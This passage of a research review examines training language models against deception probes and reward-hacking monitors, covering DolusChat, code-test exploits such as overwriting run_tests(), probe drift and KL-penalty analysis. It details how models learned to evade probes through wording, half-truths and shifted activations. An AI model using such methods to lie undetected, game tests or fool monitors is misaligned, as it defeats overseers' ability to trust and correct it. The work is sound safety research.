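The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The four lies did badly overall, with a combined advantage of −2.5, but the update still makes the missed lie more likely and pushes it 2.6 times as hard as each truthful answer. If the missed lie shares a trait with other missed lies, such as vagueness, the model will produce more lies of that kind in later groups.

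### When the gradient passes through the probe

An activation probe allows a second kind of pressure, because its score depends on the model's internal activations, which depend on the weights. A developer can differentiate the score with respect to the weights and lower it directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of such a penalty into two terms. Leaving out their weighting over time, it is

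$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big]$$

The first term changes which responses the model writes, and the second changes the score that the same response gets. A developer can remove the second term by "detaching" the score, which means treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. Pressure is indirect if only the first term is present, and direct if the gradient also passes through the detector.

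A probe with two inputs shows how easy the second route is. Let its weights be $w = (3, 4)$ with no constant term, and suppose the activations for some lie give a weighted sum of 2, which the probe converts to a score of 0.88. Moving the activations by $-0.1w$, or $(-0.3, -0.4)$, lowers the sum by 2.5 to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, while the wording of the lie stays the same. Training can find this shift immediately because the derivative of the sum with respect to the activations is $w$ itself.

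This route needs a differentiable score, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists that requirement as the main drawback of such gradients. Word counts and TRACE aren't differentiable. The average token probability is differentiable if it is calculated from the model in training, because the model could become more confident about exactly the same words. Some distributional signals are therefore as exposed to direct pressure as probes are.

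Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two kinds of pressure on the same model, but for reward hacking rather than deception. Their monitor condenses the history of a model's activations into a few numbers and uses them to estimate whether each token is part of a hack. They built it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that rarely hacked at first, then trained the model on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Without a monitor, this training made hacking frequent. In the indirect version, the model lost 4 points for each flagged token, and heavily flagged responses lost their reward for passing the tests. In the direct version, they added the monitor's score to the training loss and let the gradient pass through the monitor.

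After 720 training steps, the models were fed a fixed set of responses known to contain hacks. These responses no longer set off the monitor's original alarm in models trained with the direct penalty, but the monitor still detected nearly all of them in models trained with the indirect one. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the activations. Fel and colleagues likewise found that their original probes stayed largely reliable in runs where no gradient passed through the score.

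These results favour indirect pressure, but the test was fairly easy. The monitor was very accurate from the start and hacking stayed near zero throughout the indirect runs, so there were few hacks that the monitor missed and training could reward.

### Why indirect pressure can still teach evasion

Suppose every lie a model can tell is either always caught or always missed. A true positive rate of 70% then describes only the model's current mix of lies. A missed lie always earns 2 and the truth earns 1, so missed lies become more common relative to the truth at each step, however rare they were at first. With unlimited training, accurate rewards and no other constraint on the model, it would end up telling only missed lies. This would happen with any detector that misses some lies, even one that catches 99% of them at the start.

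Real training stops long before that, and the reward is usually imperfect. An accurate detector can therefore produce an honest model only if the lies it misses are too rare for training to find, too hard to recognise as a type, or too far from the model's usual behaviour.

A model can also evade a probe under indirect pressure without changing its text much. Fel and colleagues note that detaching the score doesn't freeze the probe's input activations, which still change whenever the weights do. Some of these changes may lower the scores of lies by accident, and the reward would then reinforce them. This can happen without the score's derivative, though less efficiently than by following it.

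### The DolusChat experiment

Cundy and Gleave studied training in which the detector has even less direct contact with the model. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to build DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, an AI assistant has a list of facts, including something it has a reason to hide. A user asks about it, and each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies any problem.

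The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers set aside 5% of the conversations for the detector, a linear probe, and another 5% for the final evaluation. They used the remaining 58,500 pairs for training, where the probe's result determined how a simulated labeller judged each pair. If the probe flagged a lie, an expensive expert reviewed it and strongly preferred the truth. If the probe missed a lie, a cheap labeller preferred it to the truth. The cheap labeller is meant to represent customers or reviewers, who may reward a pleasing falsehood if they can't check it.

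A formula turned the values of 2, 1 and −1 into choices:

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_\text{truth}}}{e^{R_\text{truth}} + e^{R_\text{lie}}}$$

For a missed lie, this gives $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or 27%, so the lie wins 73% of the time. A caught lie wins 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for this last figure, but their formula gives 12%, which is also the figure in the follow-up by Hollinsworth and colleagues.)

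From then on, training didn't use the probe. The researchers first fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers. For GRPO, they then trained a reward model, a second network that learns from the labelled pairs to score any answer, and used its scores as the reward. The language model could learn evasion only from the probe's mistakes as the reward model had imperfectly copied them.

Models trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector, a probe that helped to label the data, when its true positive rate during labelling was below about 75%. They gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, and nearly all of these got past the probe. With true positive rates above 90%, the models were mostly honest. Models trained with DPO, a method that doesn't sample new answers during training, lied less than 25% of the time at the true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic.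 Cundy and Gleave varied the true positive rate by changing the threshold of the same probe, not by using different kinds of detector.

### Accuracy

If the probe caught lies purely at random, with a true positive rate of $t$, a lie would earn on average

$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

The average lie earns the same reward as the truth, 1, when the true positive rate $t$ is one third. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss should become honest. The preference labels give almost the same threshold. A reward model that learned only whether an answer was a lie, and not whether the probe would catch it, would start to score the truth above lies at a true positive rate of about 38%.

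The observed switch to honesty came at a true positive rate of about 75%, although lying in general already earned less reward than honesty at rates well below that. This gap is the best evidence in the experiment that the models learned which lies escape detection. The average reward for lying, $2-3t$, uses the true positive rate on the lies in the dataset. Once a model shifts to other lies, the true positive rate on its own answers can fall well below one third, and lying then earns more reward than honesty.

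In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar break-even rule for GRPO without any lie detector. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a program has a bug. The answer "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, since tests can't prove a program correct. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. On a program with a bug, "correct" is a bluff, and honesty has the higher expected reward if $pr > b$, where $p$ is the chance that the model's failing input is valid. Across seven conditions involving logic puzzles, code and school maths, no run that started above this break-even point ended with a model that nearly always bluffed.

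Runs that started below it could end in either honesty or bluffing, because practice changed $p$. In each of nine matched pairs of runs, one run checked attempts and rewarded the valid ones, while the other gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. Five of the nine runs with checking stayed honest or recovered, and two were undecided after training. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. Checking gave the model an incentive to improve its honest attempts, and in some runs they improved quickly enough to overtake the bluffs.

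In DolusChat, the truth always earns a reward of 1, but with practice the model can get better at telling lies that pass the detector. Honesty can therefore lose to lying even if it starts far above the break-even point.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that the most accurate settings produced honest models because the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn what they had in common. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, a probe with a true positive rate of 70% misses about 17,550, one with 95% misses 2,925, and one with 99% misses 585. Cundy and Gleave also built a stronger reward model, which learned directly from the values of 2, 1 and −1 instead of from noisy preferences. With this reward model, the probe needed a higher true positive rate before the trained model became honest, because the reward model learned more accurately which lies the probe missed.

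They doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's ability to recognise missed lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, but the trained model's lying rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. The effect of the KL penalty, described below, may explain why the jump was so large.

Catching more lies also means flagging more honest answers. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, this probe caught about 68% of lies, which is low enough that training against it teaches evasion instead of honesty. With a rate of 1% it caught about 91%, and to catch more than 99% it had to flag over a tenth of honest answers. An expert has to spend time on every flag, so a company that raises the threshold to save money could end up training its model to evade the detector.

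The scheme is attractive because it saves expert labeling. Cundy and Gleave consider a case where only 10% of 120,000 responses are lies and a probe catches 80% of them with a 5% false positive rate. Experts then need to label about 18,000 responses, including those used to train the probe. If they instead checked 18,000 responses at random, they would catch only 15% of lies, and by the formula above a lie would still earn an average reward of 1.55. With the probe, the average is −0.4, at least until the model learns which lies the probe misses.

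### Exploration

GRPO is an on-policy method, which means that the model learns from answers it has just written itself. Cundy and Gleave sampled eight answers per prompt. If all eight are lies and a detector catches each one independently with a probability of 70%, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

A missed lie would appear in almost every group and receive the highest reward in it. The chance that a group contains a missed lie falls to 34% with a true positive rate of 95%, and to 8% with a rate of 99%.

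This example somewhat understates how well the detector would do, since a fairly honest model wouldn't tell eight lies in a row. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers to the DolusChat test prompts. At that rate, with 70% of lies caught, about 42% of groups would contain at least one missed lie. Lies told in answer to the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so a detector will often catch all of them or none, which would lower that share. But a training run goes through many thousands of groups, so the missed lies could still give the model enough examples to pick up a pattern.

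DPO (direct preference optimisation) is an off-policy method. It uses fixed pairs of answers, in this case written by other models, and needs no reward model. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its basic form minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference model, here the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, and the rejected answer less likely. The model never gets to try out a new lie and learn whether it passes.

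When the probe's true positive rate is 70%, the deceptive answer wins 12% of the comparisons where the probe catches it and 73% of those where it doesn't, or about 30% overall. A model that lied as often as the labels favoured lying would therefore lie about 30% of the time. The models trained with DPO came fairly close to this pattern, and their rate of lying rose gradually as the probe became less accurate. The models trained with GRPO changed abruptly and went far beyond what the labels favoured. Cundy and Gleave conclude that DPO may be largely unable to tailor answers to the detector.

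Exploration is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. GRPO also used a reward model, which can generalise from the labelled lies to new ones, and the two methods differ in how long they train the model and how strongly they optimise it. Varying the number of answers per group would have tested the effect of exploration more directly. DPO may also be safer here partly because it is a weaker optimiser, since on-policy methods usually produce better models. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid evasion may therefore lose some of the intended improvement from training.

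### The KL penalty

Most reinforcement learning on language models includes a term that keeps the model close to a reference model. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ now includes any detector penalty, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's own responses. Developers normally use this term to stop the text from turning into nonsense. In DolusChat it also had a large effect on honesty.

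One can work out the best possible model for this objective. Adding a constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, with multiplier $\mu$, and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

and hence

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

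Suppose that the reference model tells the truth with probability 0.9 and tells a lie that escapes the detector with probability 0.001. The lie earns 2 and the truth 1, a gap of 1. The ratio of lies to truths in the best model is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.9} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000 and the ratio is 24 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponential is only 7.4. Ignoring all other responses, the share of lies is:

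| $\beta$ | Evasive lies in the best model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A modest change in $\beta$ turns a nearly honest model into one that nearly always lies. The size of the reward gap matters just as much. If the reward model identifies evasive lies poorly and gives them an advantage of 0.5 instead of 1, the share of evasive lies at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 96% to 14%. This sensitivity could explain why a small improvement in the reward model came with a large increase in lying.

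Making evasive lies rarer helps less than one might expect. According to *SAGE* (2026), this kind of training amplifies rare responses only in proportion to their starting probability. But the exponential can make up for a very low starting probability. In the example, lies overtake the truth when $\beta$ falls below about 0.15. If the evasive lie were a thousand times rarer, with a starting probability of one in a million, this threshold would fall only to about 0.07.

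Rarity does matter a lot for whether a lie turns up in training at all. In 150,000 samples from the reference model, a lie with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 150 times on average, but a lie with a probability of one in a million would appear only 0.15 times. Training probably couldn't reward the second lie because it would never be sampled, even if the best possible model would tell it constantly. The formula describes the result of training to completion, but limited sampling may stop training much earlier.

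Cundy and Gleave's results broadly fit this explanation. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies for $\beta$ below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. With a true positive rate of about 91%, $\beta$ made much less difference. For DPO it made almost none, at least with a true positive rate of about 90%, where the rate of lying stayed below 10% even at very small values of $\beta$. How well the made-up example matches the real threshold doesn't mean much, because I chose the example's starting probabilities for convenience and a learned reward model has its own scale.

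A KL penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this in fourteen groups of experiments by predicting the final model's behavior from the reference model's rate of undetected lying and the reward model's preference for undetected lies. In twelve of the fourteen, they found no significant difference between the effects of these two predictors. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of the penalty's weight, $\beta$, because they want training to change the model a great deal. A penalty strong enough to prevent evasion might also prevent much of that learning.

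### What the evasive answers looked like to the probe

Cundy and Gleave compared the probe's scores for three trained models on 100 test prompts:

| Training | True positive rate in labelling | Answers that were lies | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Much like those of honest answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, but many far above those of honest answers |
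| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher than those of honest answers |

The second model had learned to keep its answers' probe scores below the threshold used in training, but the distribution of those scores was unlike that of either the truthful or the deceptive answers in the dataset. A lower threshold could therefore still catch many of these lies, though it would also raise more false alarms. This would work less well for the DPO model, because 85% of its answers were true and the lower threshold would flag many of those too.

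Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar pattern in models that had never trained against a probe. They fitted a probe before training and applied it to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on logic puzzles. The probe still ranked the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models bluffed. In both studies the threshold failed before the ranking did, which a developer who looked only at the number of alarms would miss.

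In the DolusChat experiment, the probe's scores came from the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's answers. The trained model couldn't lower these scores by changing its own activations, so it must have evaded the probe through the text of its answers. The probe was therefore a fixed function of the text, much like a perplexity score from a separate model. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to distributional signals than most experiments with probes, though Cundy and Gleave didn't train against any such signal.

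The researchers also examined one test conversation by hand. The probe gave plain lies a score above 0.999, even in Russian or in verse. But a lie that borrowed words common in the dataset's truthful answers scored only 0.07, so the probe relied partly on vocabulary. Of three answers sampled from a model trained with GRPO, a half-truth that admitted part of what the assistant was hiding scored lowest (about 0.000002), an evasive answer scored higher, and a direct lie scored highest (about 0.12). Some of the evasion may therefore be a shift from outright lies to misleading half-truths, which are also harder for a human or another language model to classify.

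At very small values of $\beta$, nearly all the answers followed the same template. A person reading a few of them would notice something odd, even if the probe didn't flag them.

### Larger models and less tidy data

The original experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended it to Llama models with up to 405 billion and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Since the same $\beta$ allows different amounts of change in different models, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

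It wasn't obvious in advance that larger models would do better, because although their probes are more accurate, their reward models can also learn more about which lies go undetected. At true positive rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that the larger reference models made up for this by lying less to begin with, so the improvement may depend on starting from a model that is already fairly honest. The 14% figure also counts only lies that the probe scored below a fixed threshold of 0.999, so the total rate of lying could be higher.

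The follow-up also shows that a detector's false positive rate depends heavily on its training data. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on MASK, another dataset of lies told under pressure, these rates rose to 3.7% for Llama and to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. False positives were also common when the probe had learned from text written by other models but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own answers. In that case, the probe flagged more than half of the honest answers at high true positive rates.

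False alarms matter more in a cheaper version of the scheme, which has no expert reviewers and treats every flagged answer as bad, so honest answers that resemble lies also lose reward. In Cundy and Gleave's early runs of this version, lying increased again when the true positive rate went above 90%, possibly because the penalties on honest answers gave the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this problem, even in a case where the probe flagged about half of the honest answers.

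Both studies trained models on DolusChat, whose lies contradict facts visible in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could catch most of them. Neither study trained a model on lies that the text doesn't reveal. A formula did the labelling, and it always compared one true answer with one false one, whereas most pairs in real preference data differ in helpfulness, style and many other ways. The dataset also has no measure of how well an answer performs its task. In practice, a model might lie to hide a failed task, and a detector penalty would then compete with a reward for seeming to succeed.

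## What happened when other probes were used as training rewards?

Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie in ways that a probe missed. Other teams have also used activation probes in training and often got better behaviour, but most targeted flattery, false facts, toxic comments and cheating on code rather than lying. A model that hallucinates may not know that what it states is false, and a toxic comment is openly toxic, so neither is strategic deception. These experiments are useful mainly as evidence of what a probe penalty does to a model and to the probe. None of the teams trained against a distributional or structural signal.

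### Probes that read a separate network

Reward models trained on human preferences often give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and penalised them. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open-source models less sycophantic. The probe used the reward model's activations, so the language model could influence the score only through its text.

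In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire used probes as training rewards to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Fact-checking a long answer takes many web searches, which is too expensive to repeat throughout training. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, check a sample of claims with web search, and trained probes to predict its verdicts. They estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with roughly $3,800 for the probes.

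One probe picks out the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false. When that chance is high, the model gets a separate prompt in which it must maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two reward probes then grade its reply, one for retractions and one for corrections.

During training, the reward probes never read the activations of the model that is learning. A frozen copy of the original model processes the reply, and the probes read the copy's activations. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $h_{\theta_0}(x,y)$ for the copy's activations on prompt $x$ and reply $y$, the probe $g$ gives the score

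$$s(x,y) = g\big(h_{\theta_0}(x,y)\big)$$

The current weights don't appear in this formula, so a change in the model's own activations affects the reward only if it also changes the text. Using a frozen copy therefore prevents the model from evading the probe through altered activations, but not through text that the probe misclassifies. DolusChat had the same safeguard, and the models there evaded the probe through their wording.

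Prasad and colleagues tried to limit that second problem by multiplying the probe's score by two others:

$$\text{reward} = \text{legibility} \times \text{substantiveness} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma model reads the reply and scores its legibility and its substantiveness, which measures whether it stays on topic. A garbled reply with a probe score of 0.95 but a legibility score of 0.1 would get a reward below 0.1. A clear correction with a probe score of 0.7, and 0.9 for both legibility and substantiveness, would get 0.57. Nonsense therefore gets little reward, though a fluent and specific falsehood might still score well on all three.

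The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, comes from comparing the original model on its own with the trained model inside the full system. In that system, probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes, the model drafts 32 repairs for each one, and the system inserts the best repair into the answer. If the original model made 100 false claims, training alone would remove about 10. Another 35 would disappear because the model makes fewer mistakes in the rest of an answer after seeing corrections in it. The repairs themselves would remove 13 more.

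Much of the second effect doesn't depend on training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter web article about the same work, reports that inserted repairs reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% even when the untrained model wrote them. The 10% is therefore the best measure of how much training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so saying less doesn't explain the 10%. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If it consistently mislabelled some claims and the probes learned the same mistakes, the evaluation would miss them too, although the team also audited labels by hand.

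In a test on one training run, the reward probes still worked after training, selecting repairs about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. This is encouraging, but using the frozen copy had removed the incentive for those activations to change. The system's weak point was detecting hallucinations. The flagging probe, which played no part in the reward, caught only 56% of them when the system inserted repairs as it wrote. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this.

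### Toxicity, and whether a probe survives

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested more directly what training does to a probe. The study had a version of Gemma-3-1B with no alignment training reply to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe took the average activation at layer 20 as input. A separate text classifier supplied the probes' labels and later measured the trained models' toxicity, so the measure of success was only partly independent of the probes.

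In the main experiment, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The probe's scores were used to select the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The probe read only the original model's activations, as with Goodfire's frozen copy. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to reproduce toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. They let the gradient pass through the probe, which puts direct pressure on the activations.

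After training, the researchers tested the probes used in training, probes held out from it, and new probes trained on the final model. Before training, the model's replies were toxic 22% to 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
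| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, probe penalty | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The last row covers both the one-probe and ten-probe cases. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies, which is too small to show that the direct penalty reduced toxicity. The fall from 23% to about 14% with DPO is more convincing.

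Toxicity remained detectable in every run that used a probe in training. Using ten probes instead of one raised the accuracy of held-out probes after DPO but made little difference after fine-tuning. It didn't reduce toxicity further in either case. Wehner and Fritz consider several probes largely unnecessary if developers can train a new one afterwards, but their evidence for retraining is mixed. After the direct penalty, new probes recovered the little accuracy that the old ones had lost. After DPO with one probe, the new probes were no better than the held-out ones, and after DPO with the text classifier they were worse.

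Surprisingly, training with a text classifier damaged the probes more than training with a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer replies by their probe scores helps preserve the features that the probe reads. The difference could also be noise, since each condition had only one run.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a much clearer failure when the training loss acts directly on a model's activations. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses harmful requests and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse them. The loss pushed activations to the harmless side of a probe's boundary, and a KL term kept each model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. With a fixed probe, the activations quickly crossed the boundary, but the answers stayed harmful. When the researchers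 refitted the probe to the current activations after every update, the answers became much less harmful.

When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, so the models didn't exactly learn to refuse. The same method with deception probes made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. No other experiment here came as close to reducing lies. In both cases, a newly trained probe could detect the target property about as well as before.

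The fixed probe in this study read a model that kept changing, whereas Prasad and colleagues fixed both the probe and the model it read. Fel and colleagues compared a frozen copy with continuously updated probes in the same harmfulness setting. Training with the frozen copy produced less harmful models at equal usefulness, and those models were also easier to monitor afterwards.

### A probe penalty for cheating on code

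Cheating on code is easier to measure because a program can check for it. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), Qwen3-4B solves programming problems whose prompts mention that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, and a wrong answer can earn full reward. Before training, the model did this or tried to in only 0.09% of answers. When trained without countermeasures, it discovered the loophole in every run, usually within 100 steps, and the final models exploited it in 79% of test answers.

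The probe was trained on examples of this same hack. When it flagged an answer, the model lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn. No gradient passed through the probe. None of the three runs with this penalty ended in hacking, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. The model hacked in one of three runs with an artificial monitor that was given the correct labels and flipped 10% of them at random.

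No run with the probe penalty contained more than three hacks out of roughly 51,000 answers, so nearly all the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms. The 80% figure therefore implies a false positive rate of around 20%, but provides almost no evidence about the share of hacks the probe would catch.

The signs of evasion came from other runs. The researchers also tried screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the training update instead of penalising them. One of the three runs with probe screening ended in hacking, and the probe's accuracy fell sharply during that run. In another run, the model's answers grew much longer, which helped hacks get past a language model acting as judge. The researchers also noticed more superfluous and misleading code comments in the answers that a monitor missed. At one point they attribute these comments to a run with a probe penalty, but their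 results show no hacking in any such run, so they may mean the screening run that ended in hacking.

Three runs are too few to settle much, and the follow-up was less encouraging. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated each condition ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most runs with the penalty still ended in hacking. Their main probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy rather than on this loophole, and it read layer 22 of the model being trained rather than a frozen copy.

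To find out how, they scored the same answers twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original's. At first, hacks got past the probe because of their wording, which scored low even with the original model's activations. Once hacking was common, the trained model's activations also shifted, which lowered the score by another 0.24 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. The shift was largest at layer 22 and did not appear in probes at layers 9, 27 and 35. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor kept working under indirect pressure, but this result shows that a probe may fail under it, even when no gradient passes through the probe.

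*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) makes the same comparison in an audit of 266 training runs from an earlier project. It warns that a low probe score doesn't guarantee honesty, because evasion through wording, for example, can produce low scores in both models.

Wong and colleagues also tried a probe closer to the one in the original benchmark. They trained it on hacks from three unmonitored runs. It suppressed hacking when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. The activations didn't drift in the repeated runs, but in the new ones they drifted by 0.32, more than with the general deception probe. This test used an easier mix of problems, some of which had also supplied training data for the probe.

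Drift can happen without hacking because false alarms also lower a model's reward. In one run, a very sensitive deception probe flagged about 60% of answers early on and almost none by the end, and the model never hacked. The drift made the probe more accurate on the answers the model was writing, but it might also have made the probe less sensitive to a later hack. Drift is therefore a reason to check a model, but it doesn't show that the model is cheating.

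Stronger penalties reduced hacking but caused some runs to collapse into useless answers that the probe didn't flag. This happened in 40% of runs when Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and set its maximum at twice the reward for a correct solution. One such answer was a program that only printed "Hello, world!".

### Was a good answer easy to find and well paid?

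The results may be mixed because a penalty works when the model can easily find a good answer that earns more reward than evasion does.

| Experiment | Was a good answer easy to find? | Did it pay best? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, DPO | Yes, most replies were already harmless | Yes | Less toxicity, probes still accurate |
| Hallucination repairs | Yes, the model could retract the claim | Yes | Fewer false claims, probes still accurate |
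| DolusChat | Yes, the truth was in the prompt | No, a missed lie paid more | Honesty or evasion, depending on the true positive rate |
| Code, general deception probe | No, the model solved about 20% of problems at first | No | Most runs hacked |
| Code, probe trained on the loophole | Partly, about 38% | Yes | Hacking suppressed, some drift |

For code, one can calculate which answer pays best. In Wong and colleagues' set-up, code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. Let $t$ be the probe's true positive rate, $f$ its false positive rate, and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt is correct. A hack then earns $3.5 - 3t$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3p - 3f$, so honesty pays more if

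$$p > 1 - t + f$$

On earlier examples of the hack, the general deception probe had a true positive rate of 51% and a false positive rate of about 10%. At those rates, honesty would earn more reward than hacking only if the model solved more than 59% of the problems, but its success rate was around 35% when hacking emerged. The probe trained on the loophole detected roughly 90% of hacks with a false positive rate of about 5%, which lowers the threshold to 15%. The results match these predictions, though the true and false positive rates are from before training and would change as the model adapted.

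Wong and colleagues tested the role of difficulty more directly by training models on problems of different difficulty without a monitor. On the hard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, it hacked in every run. On the easy ones, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it hacked in 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easy runs to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it.

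GRPO compares rewards within each group of answers, which can explain this. An ordinary answer earns 1.1 on average on the hard problems at the start and about 2.0 on the easy ones. The first successful hack earns 3.5, which is much further above the average on the hard problems, so GRPO reinforces it more strongly there.

Having a good answer available isn't enough to prevent evasion, though. In DolusChat, the model could easily tell the truth, but a lie that escaped the probe received twice as much reward. Under direct pressure, a model may evade the probe even when bad answers aren't rewarded. The loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gave no reward for harmful answers, and a harmless answer would also have satisfied the probe, yet training changed the activations instead. Fine-tuning on toxic comments was harder still, because the model had to predict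 toxic text while lowering the probe's score, and changing the activations was one of the few ways to do both.

The hallucination result gives only limited support for training against lies, because Goodfire's model earned a good reward for retracting a claim. A model that lies to cover up a failed task would often lose reward by admitting the failure, so its situation is closer to the one in DolusChat.

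Two other environments from Wong and colleagues allow a closer comparison. In one, Qwen3-4B answers medical questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and agreeing with the wrong suggestion earns 0.5, but the model still learned to agree, presumably because agreeing is easier than diagnosing. A simple probe penalty had no effect. When they used a more sensitive probe and easier questions, and replaced the penalty with screening, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

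In the other, the model writes short biographies and the reward counts the number of factual claims twice. The model could raise its reward by adding true details, but a small model can recall few. Without a monitor, it learned to invent details. Its average reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42, while the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. A simple probe penalty again failed, and the improved version reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points.

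The contrast with Goodfire's result supports the explanation, since one model could earn reward by admitting doubt and the other couldn't. But the probes also differed. The biography probe had an AUROC of 0.68, while Goodfire's flagging probe had 0.94 on its validation data. Detector quality clearly matters by itself, because using a stronger language model to read the biographies, with a lower threshold for flagging, almost eliminated invented details, even though undetected ones would still have earned a high reward.

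## What happens when training penalises the form of the reasoning?

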